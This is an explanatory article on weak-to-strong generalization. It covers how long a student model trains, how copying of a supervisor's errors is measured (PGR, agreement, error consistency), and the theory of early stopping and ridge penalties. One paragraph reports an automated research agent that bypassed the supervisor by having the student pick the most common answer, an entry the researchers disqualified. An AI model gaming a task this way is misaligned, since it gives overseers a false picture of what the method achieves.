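# How training duration affects whether a student model copies its supervisor's mistakes

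## Students, supervisors and how copied mistakes are counted

In machine learning, a student is a model that learns from labels, scores or sample outputs provided by a supervisor. The supervisor may be a person or another model, such as a reward model, which scores outputs. For example, chat assistants learn from human ratings, and engineers make cheap models by training them on the outputs of expensive ones. A student can reproduce its supervisor's mistakes or become more accurate than its supervisor, depending partly on how long it trains.

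In one well-studied set-up, a small model supervises a large one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated it with public models. EleutherAI's supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its student was Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. In one task, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The researchers first took the small model, which was already trained, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on true labels for this task. The small model then labelled a second batch of questions, and the large model learned from those labels alone.

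The ground truth is the set of true answers to the test questions. The student never sees it in training, but researchers use it afterwards to grade the student. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. That copy's accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done with a faultless supervisor. When a stronger student outperforms the weaker supervisor that trained it, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues found it in nearly every setting they tried.

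### What happens during training

For each question, the student outputs a probability that the proposed answer is correct. The loss measures how badly that probability fits the supervisor's label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student gave to the label, so the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, which doesn't depend on the ground truth. If the supervisor marks a correct answer as incorrect, a student that is 90% sure the answer is correct has a loss of 2.30, and the next change to its parameters pushes it toward the supervisor's mistake.

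A step is one update to the student, made using a small batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps. EleutherAI trained students for up to three epochs, so a student that completed all three was trained on every label three times. During training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the student at particular steps. Comparing checkpoints from a single run is the most direct way to see what extra training does.

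Training to convergence means training until the loss on the supervisor's signal stops falling. Deciding when that has happened takes some judgement because, as Google warns, the loss can stay flat for many steps and then start falling again. Early stopping ends training before the student fits the signal as closely as it could. The standard method sets aside some labelled examples as a validation set and stops when the loss on them begins to rise. This method is flawed when the supervisor is imperfect, because the validation labels usually come from the supervisor too, as they did in EleutherAI's runs. Researchers who have the true answers can instead use them to pick the best checkpoint, which is called oracle stopping. It measures how much a perfect stopping rule would help, but it can't be used without the true answers.

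Weight decay is another way to limit how closely the student fits the labels, however long it trains. It adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which pulls them toward zero. In linear regression, this is called a ridge penalty.

### Two meanings of overfitting

Overfitting usually means that a model has memorized its training examples one by one. Neural networks do this easily. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) describes experiments in which networks fitted pure noise without substantially longer training. A student that memorizes has in effect stored facts such as "question 412 is labeled incorrect", which have no direct bearing on questions it has never seen. Memorizing wrong labels can still hurt accuracy on new data, which often rises and then falls when many training labels are wrong. But there is no particular reason for the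 new errors to occur on the same questions that the supervisor gets wrong.

Copying can also mean that the student learns how the supervisor tends to answer. Suppose the small supervisor accepts almost any proposed answer that repeats a technical term from the question. The large student can learn this habit from hundreds of examples without memorizing any of them, then apply it to questions that neither model has seen. On those new questions, the student's answers match the supervisor's labels more closely than the correct answers do, because the student also reproduces the supervisor's errors.

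"Copying" here means repeating the supervisor's errors on items outside the training set. It is a learned habit, distinct from memorizing training examples. More data is the usual remedy for memorization, but it makes copying worse because each additional example is further evidence of how the supervisor behaves. Burns and colleagues point out that naive training on unlimited data should end in perfect imitation. Copying also doesn't require repeated examples. On one of their tasks, true accuracy started to fall well before the end of the first epoch, while every batch was still new and the student could not yet gain anything by remembering examples it had already seen.

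### Counting the copied errors

The most common yardstick is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences, while nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days.

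PGR measures only the outcome, so it can't show how the student reached it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one of those agents, working on a set of mathematics problems, bypassed the supervisor and told the student to choose the most common answer. The researchers disqualified that entry. Detecting copying also requires measuring student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer.

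Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no items. The supervisor gets 70 right, the student gets 78 right, and they agree on 80. Because each item has only two possible answers, those 80 consist of *a* items that both get right and *b* items that both get wrong, so *a* + *b* = 80. The student's 78 right answers consist of the *a* items that both get right and the 30 − *b* supervisor mistakes that it avoids, so *a* + 30 − *b* = 78, or *a* − *b* = 48. Hence *a* = 64 and *b* = 16, which means the student repeats 16 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

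| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Supervisor wrong | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The student repeats 16 of the supervisor's 30 errors (about 53%) and 64 of its 70 correct answers (about 91%). It corrects the other 14 errors but gets six items wrong that the supervisor had right, for a net gain of eight. If the ceiling is 86, PGR is (78 − 70)/(86 − 70) = 0.5.

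A student can copy many more of its supervisor's errors and still have the same PGR. If agreement rises to 90 while all three accuracies stay the same, the student repeats 21 of the 30 errors, or 70%, and gets only one of the supervisor's right answers wrong, but its PGR is still 0.5. Agreement by itself is just as ambiguous, because it goes up whether the student adopts the supervisor's correct answers or its wrong ones. But student and supervisor can share at most 70 right answers here, so agreement of 80 guarantees at least ten shared errors. For this reason, Burns and colleagues use agreement above the supervisor's accuracy as a sign of imitation.

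A shared error is not always a copied one. Some questions are hard for everybody, and two models can go wrong on them separately. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, discuss a correction for chance that earlier work on image classifiers introduced under the name error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

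Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22 = 0.61, which gives a *k* of about 0.48 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete overlap. The student shared 53% of the supervisor's errors, while an independent student with the same 78% accuracy would have shared 22%. On tests with more than two options, the formula overstates similarity because it counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues propose a version that compares the answers themselves.

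Comparing shared mistakes with the number expected if models erred independently overstates copying, because models tend to get the same hard items wrong. A better baseline is the same student trained without the supervisor. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, made this comparison in particle physics, where a tagger must decide whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. They trained five small students under each of six larger models, using both true labels and the larger model's outputs, and trained the same students on true labels alone. In all 30 pairings, the supervised student repeated more of its supervisor's false alarms, in which background sprays are mistaken for top quarks, than the same student trained on labels alone. When two supervisors disagreed about a background spray, a student was also more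 likely to accept it if its own supervisor had, which general difficulty cannot easily explain. Supervision still removed many more mistakes than it added.

Goel and colleagues measure the same thing by sorting the test items. Across 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models, they looked at items that the supervisor got wrong but that the same student model got right when fine-tuned on ground truth instead. The supervised student was right on 71.9% of these items. Because the tasks have two possible answers, it gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. Chance differences between training runs must account for some of that 28.1%, but it is a much closer measure of copying than raw overlap.

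Their sorting also shows a weakness in PGR. The ceiling is an estimate, and a student could in principle exceed it. On items where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so a student can learn correct answers from a weak supervisor that the ceiling model misses.

### Random and systematic errors

Two supervisors with equal accuracy can produce very different students if one makes random errors and the other makes systematic ones. Random errors can't be predicted from the input, while systematic errors occur predictably on a recognizable kind of input.

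Suppose a student has unlimited data, can identify the right answer to every question, and can tell long questions from short ones. Its loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often the supervisor gives each label to each kind of question. At one extreme, the supervisor is 70% accurate and its mistakes are random. The best-fitting student then puts 70% on the true answer to every question, which is more than half, so it answers them all correctly. At the other extreme, the supervisor gets the longest 30% of questions wrong and all the others right. The best-fitting student then gets the same questions wrong, and PGR is 0.

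A student trained to convergence can even do worse than its supervisor when the supervisor mislabels most, but not all, items of a recognizable kind. Suppose half of the questions are long, and the supervisor gets 60% of the long ones wrong and every short one right, making it 70% accurate overall. The wrong answer is the more common label on long questions, so the student gives it every time and its accuracy drops to 50%. If the supervisor got fewer than half of the long questions wrong, the student would learn to answer them all correctly.

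"Recognizable" has to mean recognizable to the student in question. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a simple class of students, which fit numerical targets by projecting them onto the patterns they can represent. If *e* is the supervisor's error and *Pe* the part of it that the student can represent, the student's average squared error is

$$A + \|Pe\|^2$$

where *A* is the error it would make even with clean labels. The rest of *e* drops out. In one of their examples the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two cases, yet the student ends up at 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the larger part of the error lies within its reach. So a supervisor's accuracy does not tell anyone what its student will inherit. Burns and colleagues found much the same with language models, whose results varied widely across sets of labels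 with identical error rates.

The effect of longer training depends on whether the supervisor's errors are random or systematic. A student can fit random errors only by memorizing them, which more data makes less likely. It can learn systematic errors as a rule, and it then reaches the lowest loss by copying the supervisor faithfully, errors included. Stopping early reduces this copying only if the student learns the correct answers before it learns the systematic errors.

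### Two claims about training length

The advice to stop early rests partly on the claim that longer training raises copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping as one explanation for why students beat their supervisors, alongside greater capacity than the supervisor and heavier or different regularization (constraints on fit, such as weight decay). A fair test therefore holds the model, data and constraints fixed and measures the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies at each checkpoint, using items not used in training. Falling accuracy is weaker evidence of copying, because a student can also lose accuracy by making mistakes on items that the supervisor got right.

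Even if the claim holds, stopping early may be unnecessary. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, for one kind of network trained on abundant data, there is a point early in training when the student fits every correctly labelled training example and outperforms its supervisor. It also notes that, with finite data, a student can outperform its supervisor without early stopping.

The other claim is that someone without ground truth can find the best moment to stop training. This could be false even if the first claim is true, because every run may have a best checkpoint that the trainer can't identify from anything they can measure. The obvious measure is agreement with the supervisor's labels, but in the example above, a perfect copy of the supervisor would score 100% and a student that is always right would score 70%.

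## Why a student can learn the correct pattern before the errors

Whether early stopping reduces copying depends on what the student learns first. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a student's parameters to lower the loss, fits some patterns much sooner than others. In a few models simple enough to analyze exactly, most of the supervisor's errors lie in the patterns the student learns last.

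### Fast and slow components

Suppose a student predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding the results. The features are uncorrelated and each averages zero. Feature *i* has variance *ψ<sub>i</sub>* (psi), which measures how much the feature differs from one input to the next. The supervisor produces its labels with the same kind of sum, using weight *s<sub>i</sub>* on feature *i*. The student starts with every weight at zero and has to learn the supervisor's weights from the labels.

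If the loss is half the average squared difference between prediction and label, its slope with respect to the student's weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is *ψ<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*). Each step of gradient descent multiplies this slope by the learning rate, which the trainer sets, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a variance of 1, each step closes 10% of the gap between *w<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>i</sub>*, so the gap halves in about seven steps. With a variance of 0.01, each step closes 0.1% of the gap, so halving it takes about 690 steps. A weight on a feature that hardly varies has little effect on the predictions, so correcting it hardly lowers the loss.

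When the steps are very small, each gap shrinks exponentially. The same is true of some more complicated students if components take the place of features. A component is a fixed pattern over the possible inputs, and any set of labels is a sum of components in different amounts. The student's prediction for input *x* after training time *t* is

$$f_t(x) = \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\psi_i t}\right) s_i\, \phi_i(x)$$

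where *φ<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th component, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of it in the supervisor's labels, and *ψ<sub>i</sub>* is the speed at which the student learns it. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The student has learned none of a component at the start, 63% of it when *t* = 1/*ψ<sub>i</sub>*, and more than 99% when *t* = 5/*ψ<sub>i</sub>*. Theorists choose components that are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1, so that the squared error of a prediction is just the sum of the squared errors in its coefficients. In linear regression, a ridge penalty also damps the slow components most, which makes it a close substitute for stopping early.

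The learning speeds depend on the student and the inputs, not on whether the supervisor is right, so the formula alone gives no reason to expect the student to learn the correct pattern before the errors.

### A two-component example

Suppose the truth is 1 on a fast component with *ψ* = 1 and 0 on a slow component with *ψ* = 0.01. The supervisor has 1 on the fast component, which is correct, and 0.3 on the slow one, which is pure error. Its squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. The student's squared error at time *t* is

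$$e^{-2t} + 0.09\left(1 - e^{-0.01t}\right)^2$$

The first term is the truth that the student hasn't learned yet, and the second is the error that it has already copied.

| Training time | Fast component (truth 1) | Slow component (truth 0) | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.015 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.298 | 0.089 |
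| No limit | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

At *t* = 5, very close to the best time to stop, the student's error is more than 300 times smaller than the supervisor's. By *t* = 500, almost all of that advantage is gone. The loss doesn't show this decline, because it measures the squared distance from the supervisor's labels, which falls from 0.081 at *t* = 5 to almost nothing at *t* = 500. The timing doesn't have to be exact, because the student's error stays below 0.01 from about *t* = 2.3 to *t* = 40.

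Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derived the component-by-component account for linear networks whose labels contain random noise. They point out that a network can't overtrain on such noise when every example is new. New examples don't prevent overtraining here, because the supervisor's 0.3 on the slow component is a systematic error.

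If the supervisor's coefficient on the fast component is 0.8 instead of 1, the student's coefficient climbs toward 0.8 and never passes it, so a squared error of at least 0.04 remains whenever training stops. The student's total error is lowest at about *t* = 8, where it is 0.041, compared with 0.13 for the supervisor. Stopping then removes nearly all of the supervisor's error on the slow component but none of its error on the fast component.

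Whether early stopping helps depends on where the supervisor's errors lie, and in some cases it only does harm. Suppose the correct values are 0 on the fast component and 1 on the slow one, and the supervisor's values are 0.3 and 1. The student copies the mistake on the fast component within a few units of time, then needs hundreds more to learn the correct value on the slow one. Its error stays above the supervisor's 0.09 throughout training and approaches that level only at the end.

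### Why a small supervisor's errors can be slow

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied a model in which the supervisor's errors end up on slow components because the supervisor is small. Supervisor and student are both random feature networks, which here means two-layer networks whose bottom layer has random weights that never change. Each unit in the bottom layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts only the top layer, which combines the units' outputs.

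The supervisor is weaker than the student only because it has few units and the student has many. The supervisor trains on unlimited true labels until it reaches the lowest error its units allow, so its mistakes come only from its size. The student starts with zeros in its top layer, trains on a stream of new inputs labelled by the supervisor, and stops at a chosen time. Errors are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

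Each of the supervisor's units responds to a random mixture of components, some learned quickly and others slowly. The supervisor has to reproduce the true pattern by combining a small number of these mixtures, which also adds unwanted amounts of the slow components. In an infinitely wide student, the random mixtures average out, so the student can learn each component separately, at its own speed. Training can then stop before the student has learned much of the supervisor's error.

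For this to work, the truth has to lie entirely in the fastest components. Call the number of these *K*. Let *κ* be the share of the supervisor's error that is certain to lie in slower components. In its simplest form, Medvedev and colleagues' main bound for a student stopped at time *T* is

$$L_{\text{stu}} \le (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{sup}} + \kappa\,(\psi_{K+1}T)^2 L_{\text{sup}} + \frac{e^{-\psi_K T}}{2 - e^{-\psi_K T}}$$

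where *L*<sub>sup</sub> and *L*<sub>stu</sub> are the squared errors of supervisor and student. The first term covers errors that may lie among the fast components, where stopping can't be relied on to remove them. The second is the slow error that the student has copied by time *T*, and the third is the truth that it has yet to learn. A good stopping time is long compared with 1/*ψ<sub>K</sub>*, so that the third term is small, and short compared with 1/*ψ*<sub>*K*+1</sub>, so that the second is. In the two-component example these limits are 1 and 100. If the speeds fall gradually, with no sharp drop after the *K*-th component, there may be no time that satisfies both.

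The hard part of the proof is showing that *κ* is close to 1, and Medvedev and colleagues did this for two kinds of network. In the first, the units use ReLU, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the truth is a polynomial containing only even powers, with an optional linear part. As the supervisor grows, the ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's goes to zero, so PGR goes to 1. With more than 200 input dimensions and one further assumption, called Gaussian universality, the student's error is at most of the order of

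$$L_{\text{sup}}^{1.49}$$

leaving aside constants and logarithms. The other kind of network is linear, with no ReLU. A few input directions have a variance of 1 and determine the truth, while a great many others have a much smaller variance and are irrelevant. The exponent is then 2, and the proof doesn't need Gaussian universality. Constants aside, a supervisor with an error of 0.01 can have a student with an error of 0.0001.

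Both of these results describe supervisors whose error approaches zero as they grow. Medvedev and colleagues also proved a version for linear networks in which the supervisor's error stays fixed while the problem gets bigger. In that version, the student's error is at most 100 times the square of the supervisor's, so the student is guaranteed to improve on the supervisor only when the supervisor's error is below 0.01.

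In simulations the gains were more useful. With ReLU units, 32 input dimensions, a linear truth, a student of 16,384 units and supervisors of 16 to 256 units, the best student's error was close to

$$1.18 \times L_{\text{sup}}^{1.85}$$

In one fit, a supervisor error of 0.3 gives a student error of about 0.13. In the fit for linear networks, student error scaled as supervisor error to the power 2.03, and a supervisor error of 0.05 became a student error of about 0.003. Both fits rely on oracle stopping, which uses the true labels to choose when to end training. When training continued to convergence, the student ended with the same error as the supervisor.

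### The quadratic limit

An exponent of 2 is the most that anyone can get from this kind of training. Medvedev and colleagues proved that, however the student's features came about and whenever it stops,

$$L_{\text{stu}} \ge \tfrac{3}{4} L_{\text{sup}}^2$$

The proof is geometric. It treats every possible prediction rule as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The origin is the rule that always predicts zero, and the correct rule is a point at distance 1 from it.

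A supervisor trained to its lowest possible error can't do better by multiplying all its outputs by a number smaller than 1. If it could, it would not have finished training. This condition confines the supervisor to a ball that has the origin and the truth at opposite ends of a diameter. A student trained from zero by gradient descent meets the same condition with respect to the supervisor's labels, at any stopping time. It therefore lies in a second ball, with the origin and the supervisor at opposite ends. Unless the supervisor is perfect, the truth is outside this second ball, and the distance from the truth to the ball's surface is the least error that the student can have. Working out that distance gives

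$$L_{\text{stu}} \ge \frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L_{\text{sup}}} - \sqrt{1-L_{\text{sup}}}\right)^2}{4}$$

which is never less than three quarters of the supervisor's error squared.

The theorem doesn't cover the supervisor in the two-component example, with coefficients of 1 and 0.3, because that supervisor could lower its own error by scaling its outputs down slightly. Its student's error of 0.0003 therefore doesn't contradict the limit, which would be three quarters of 0.09², or 0.006. The theorem does cover a supervisor with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.3. That supervisor's error is 0.10, the lower limit on its student's error is 0.0092, and stopping at the best time gives about 0.0106.

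The limit is severe for poor supervisors. If the supervisor's error is 0.9, hardly better than predicting zero, the student's error must be at least 0.65. Chaining students so that each supervises the next helps only a little, because the last student's error is still at least a quarter of the square of the first supervisor's error.

A student that doesn't start from zero can do better than the quadratic limit allows. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a student that fine-tunes a top layer from earlier training. If that layer was already better than the supervisor, the student can end up better by any margin. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments were fine-tuned language models that had already learned a great deal, so the limit doesn't apply directly to them.

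### When the stopping time matters

The exponent of 1.49 for ReLU networks was below the limit of 2. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) closed this gap when the truth is made of a single kind of component. They used the same set-up, with an infinitely wide student, and worked out the student's error at every stopping time.

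The student's error has two parts, bias and variance, defined by imagining many supervisors of the same size, each with its own random units and its own student. Bias is the squared error of the average student. Variance is how widely the individual students scatter around that average because their supervisors have different random units. Bias falls during training as the students learn more of the correct pattern. Variance starts at zero and rises as each student picks up the peculiarities of its own supervisor. At infinite training time, the two add up to exactly the supervisor's error.

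The formula for the bias also shows which parts of the truth a student can never learn:

$$\text{bias}(t) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\nu + \psi_i e^{-\psi_i t}}{\nu + \psi_i}\right)^2 a_i^2$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of component *i* in the truth. A supervisor with *m* units can learn roughly the *m* fastest components, and *ν* (nu) is the speed at that cut-off. For a component much faster than *ν*, the fraction in brackets falls from 1 to nearly 0 during training. For a component much slower than *ν*, the fraction stays near 1 however long training lasts, because the supervisor never learned that component and the supervisor's labels contain almost none of it.

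With inputs on a sphere, components fall into groups by degree. Linear functions of the input have degree 1, quadratic ones degree 2, and so on. With *d* input dimensions, learning the components of degree *k* takes time on the order of *d*<sup>*k*+1</sup>, so in 30 dimensions degree 4 takes hundreds of times longer than degree 2. The student therefore learns simple patterns, meaning those of low degree, first.

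Suppose the correct pattern has degree 2 and the supervisor has about *d*<sup>5</sup> units, which gives it an error of order *d*<sup>−3</sup>. A student that stops before learning degree 2 hasn't learned the correct pattern. If it stops just after learning degree 2, its error is of order *d*<sup>−6</sup>, the square of the supervisor's. If it continues until it has learned degree 4, its error rises to order *d*<sup>−5</sup>, still far below the supervisor's. By the time it has learned degree 6, it has passed the limit of what the supervisor could represent, where most of the supervisor's error lies, and it has lost its advantage. In this model, then, a student trained *d*<sup>2</sup> times longer than necessary still keeps most of the benefit.

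Oliveira and Paquette's result also covers smaller supervisors. For a truth of degree *k*, the earlier bound guaranteed an improvement only when the supervisor had more than about *d*<sup>2*k*</sup> units, but they find an improvement with anything more than about *d*<sup>*k*</sup>.

### Truths with no good stopping time

A single stopping time applies to every component, which is a problem when the truth has several parts. Suppose we add a third component to the earlier example, learned as slowly as the second, with a value of 0.1 in both the truth and the supervisor. The student now learns a correct component and a wrong one at the same speed. If it has learned a fraction *p* of each, its error from the two is 0.01(1 − *p*)² + 0.09*p*², which reaches its minimum of 0.009 when *p* is 0.1. The student's error is still 10 times smaller than the supervisor's 0.09, but in the earlier example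 it was more than 300 times smaller. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) describes an early form of this problem in deep linear networks. An algorithm that set the strength of each component separately would do better than the best early stopping, but ordinary gradient descent can't set them separately.

Oliveira and Paquette found the same conflict in random feature networks. In their example the supervisor again has about *d*<sup>5</sup> units, and the truth is almost entirely of degree 2, with a small degree-4 part whose squared size is about *d*<sup>−5</sup>. Either part alone would allow the full quadratic improvement, but the two together don't. A student that stops before learning degree 4 misses the small part, which leaves an error of about *d*<sup>−5</sup>. A student that trains long enough to learn degree 4 also copies the supervisor's degree-4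 errors, which add about the same amount. Both students improve greatly on the supervisor's error of about *d*<sup>−3</sup>, but neither reaches the *d*<sup>−6</sup> of a full quadratic improvement.

Stopping early helps less when the supervisor cannot learn part of the truth. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which the supervisor has only *d*<sup>3</sup> units and the degree-4 part of the truth has a squared size of about 1/*d*. The supervisor learns the degree-2 part and almost nothing of degree 4, so its error is about 1/*d*. The best student's error is also about 1/*d*, so no stopping time improves on the supervisor by more than a constant factor. The supervisor's error shrinks toward zero as *d* grows, which shows that a low supervisor error does not guarantee that a student can correct what remains.

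Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *What Makes a Strong Model?* for linear students that see a finite number of examples once each. The student inherits the supervisor's error in full in the components it has learned, and only a small fraction of it in the rest. Anything the student can represent but the supervisor can't is the supervisor's blind spot, which adds error that unlimited data doesn't remove. In their simulations of a weak supervisor, the student's error was again lowest partway through training. Stopping before the error rose again was especially important when the truth occupied only a few components, because nearly everything the student learned late was then error.

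A supervisor's mistakes may also come from a spurious correlation, a cue that matches the right answer in its training data but not in general. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that in this case the student inherits less of the error when its features are less similar to the supervisor's. Two students trained on the same labels for the same length of time could therefore copy different amounts of the error.

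### How far the account reaches

These results come from networks whose bottom layer never changes, and mostly from infinitely wide students trained on unlimited data. Real students learn their own features, so the components and how fast each is learned change during training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proved that early stopping helps in networks that learn features, but it explains the timing differently.

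Oliveira and Paquette's ReLU results, like the exponent of 1.49, also depend on Gaussian universality, the assumption that replacing the random quantities in the model with bell-curve random numbers of the same variance would not change the errors that matter. Oliveira and Paquette's formulas closely matched simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions. But Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that the assumption can fail in random feature networks where the numbers of units and examples both grow with the square of the input dimension. When the truth depended on only a few directions in the input, the Gaussian version gave wrong predictions whenever either the training loss or the measure of success was not squared error. The papers on early stopping use squared error for both. Language-model experiments usually train with cross-entropy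 and report accuracy, so we shouldn't expect the exponents to carry over.

There is also evidence that studying networks with fixed features leads us to overestimate the harm from long training, at least when the errors are random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell 2,800 photographs of cats from 2,800 of dogs, and mixed in 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. Fixed-feature and smaller networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the car labels. Larger, deeper networks did not, and they performed best after fitting every random label. Memorizing random errors therefore need not make a network less accurate, but this is weak evidence about systematic errors.

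The order of learning is the part of the theory most likely to hold in real networks. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) proves for linear regression that a student relies less on slow components than its supervisor does, when the two have learned a faster component equally well. The supervisor has learned only part of each slow component, and the student learns only part of what the supervisor learned. If each learns 63%, the student ends up with about 40% of the component. The paper also reports the same tendency in small neural networks trained with cross-entropy.

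Language models learn in a similar order. According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, their predictions very early in training reflect how often each token (a word or piece of a word) appears, and they also learn early which tokens tend to follow which. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that more complex structure comes later. *Position* says this preference for simple statistics is related to, but not the same as, the mathematical account of fast and slow components.

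A student that learns simple patterns first will learn the truth before its supervisor's mistakes only if the truth is simpler. This holds in random feature networks, where the theorems assume a simple truth and the supervisor's errors are accidental mixtures of complicated components. A small language model's errors may instead be simple. Accepting any answer that repeats a technical term from the question is a very simple pattern, while judging whether the answer is correct may take much subtler features. A student could learn such a habit first, and stopping training early would then preserve the error and keep the student from learning the correction, as in the example where the mistake was on the fast component.

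## Weight decay, limited data and other substitutes for early stopping

A ridge penalty can substitute for early stopping, as can having few labels or parameters. These limits apply even after training converges, so a fully trained student may still beat its supervisor.

### Ridge penalties and stopping times

Take the linear student that starts with every weight at zero, and add to its loss a ridge penalty of *λ*/2 times the sum of its squared weights. The slope with respect to *w<sub>i</sub>*, the weight on feature *i*, becomes *ψ<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*) + *λw<sub>i</sub>*. Training converges when this slope reaches zero, at

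$$w_i = \frac{\psi_i}{\psi_i + \lambda}\, s_i$$

The student therefore learns a fraction *ψ*/(*ψ* + *λ*) of each component in the supervisor's labels, compared with 1 − e<sup>−*ψt*</sup> for a student trained without a penalty until time *t*.

A common rule of thumb matches a stopping time *t* with a penalty *λ* = 1/*t*. It works well for slow components, where both fractions are close to *ψt*, but less well for faster ones:

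| *ψt* | Learned by stopping at *t* | Learned with a penalty of 1/*t* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

Early stopping separates fast components from slow ones more sharply than weight decay does. In the earlier two-component example, with the truth on the fast component and the supervisor's error on the slow one, stopping at *t* = 5 gave a squared error of 0.00026. The matching weight decay penalty of 0.2 gives 0.028, about 100 times as much, because the student never learns the last sixth of the truth. The best penalty, about 0.05, gives 0.0048, which is far below the supervisor's 0.09 but still 18 times the error from stopping at the best time.

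This advantage disappears when the truth is spread evenly over the components. Advani and Saxe compared the two methods in a linear model with random, normally distributed data, where the best ridge penalty gives the lowest error any method can reach. Early stopping came very close to that error.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani proved in 2019 that, in least-squares regression, early stopping is never much worse than the matching ridge penalty. The formulas above show why. The stopped student never leaves more of a component unlearned than the ridge student does, because e<sup>−*x*</sup> is never more than 1/(1 + *x*). It also copies at most 1.30 times as much of any component. If the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the truth, the stopped student's squared error is therefore at most 1.30², or 1.69, times the ridge student's. The ridge student's error has no such limit relative to the stopped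 student's, as the factor of 100 shows.

The guarantee can fail when the supervisor's errors are related to the truth. Suppose the supervisor exaggerates, with a coefficient of 1.3 where the truth is 1. A penalty of 0.3*ψ* shrinks this to exactly 1, while stopping at the matching time leaves it at 1.25. Stopping at less than half that time would also give exactly 1, so the two methods are still interchangeable here, but the rule of thumb matches the penalty to the wrong stopping time.

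The equivalence fails more seriously when the student doesn't start from zero. Early stopping keeps a student near its starting point, but a ridge penalty pulls it toward zero. Suppose the true value of a slow component is 1, pretraining has already brought the student to 0.9, and the supervisor's labels contain only 0.3. With a speed of 0.01, stopping at *t* = 5 leaves the student at 0.87. Training to convergence with a penalty of 0.2 takes it down to 0.014, losing almost everything it learned in pretraining. To imitate early stopping in a pretrained model, the penalty would have to apply to the distance from the pretrained parameters.

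If a linear student can fit every training label, cross-entropy keeps falling as its weights grow, so they grow without limit unless a penalty stops them. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that the best stopping time here is finite. With enough data, a student that stops then gets as close as possible to the true probabilities, as measured by cross-entropy. But the proof sets the stopping time using the true parameters (oracle stopping), which are unknown in practice, and choosing a penalty raises the same difficulty.

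### The supervisor's own regularization

How much a ridge penalty can help the student depends on how the supervisor was trained. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) studied a supervisor that fits a linear model with a ridge penalty to noisy true labels. The student fits the same kind of model to pseudolabels, which are model-generated labels used as training targets. All features have variance 1, and the squared true weights sum to about 1.

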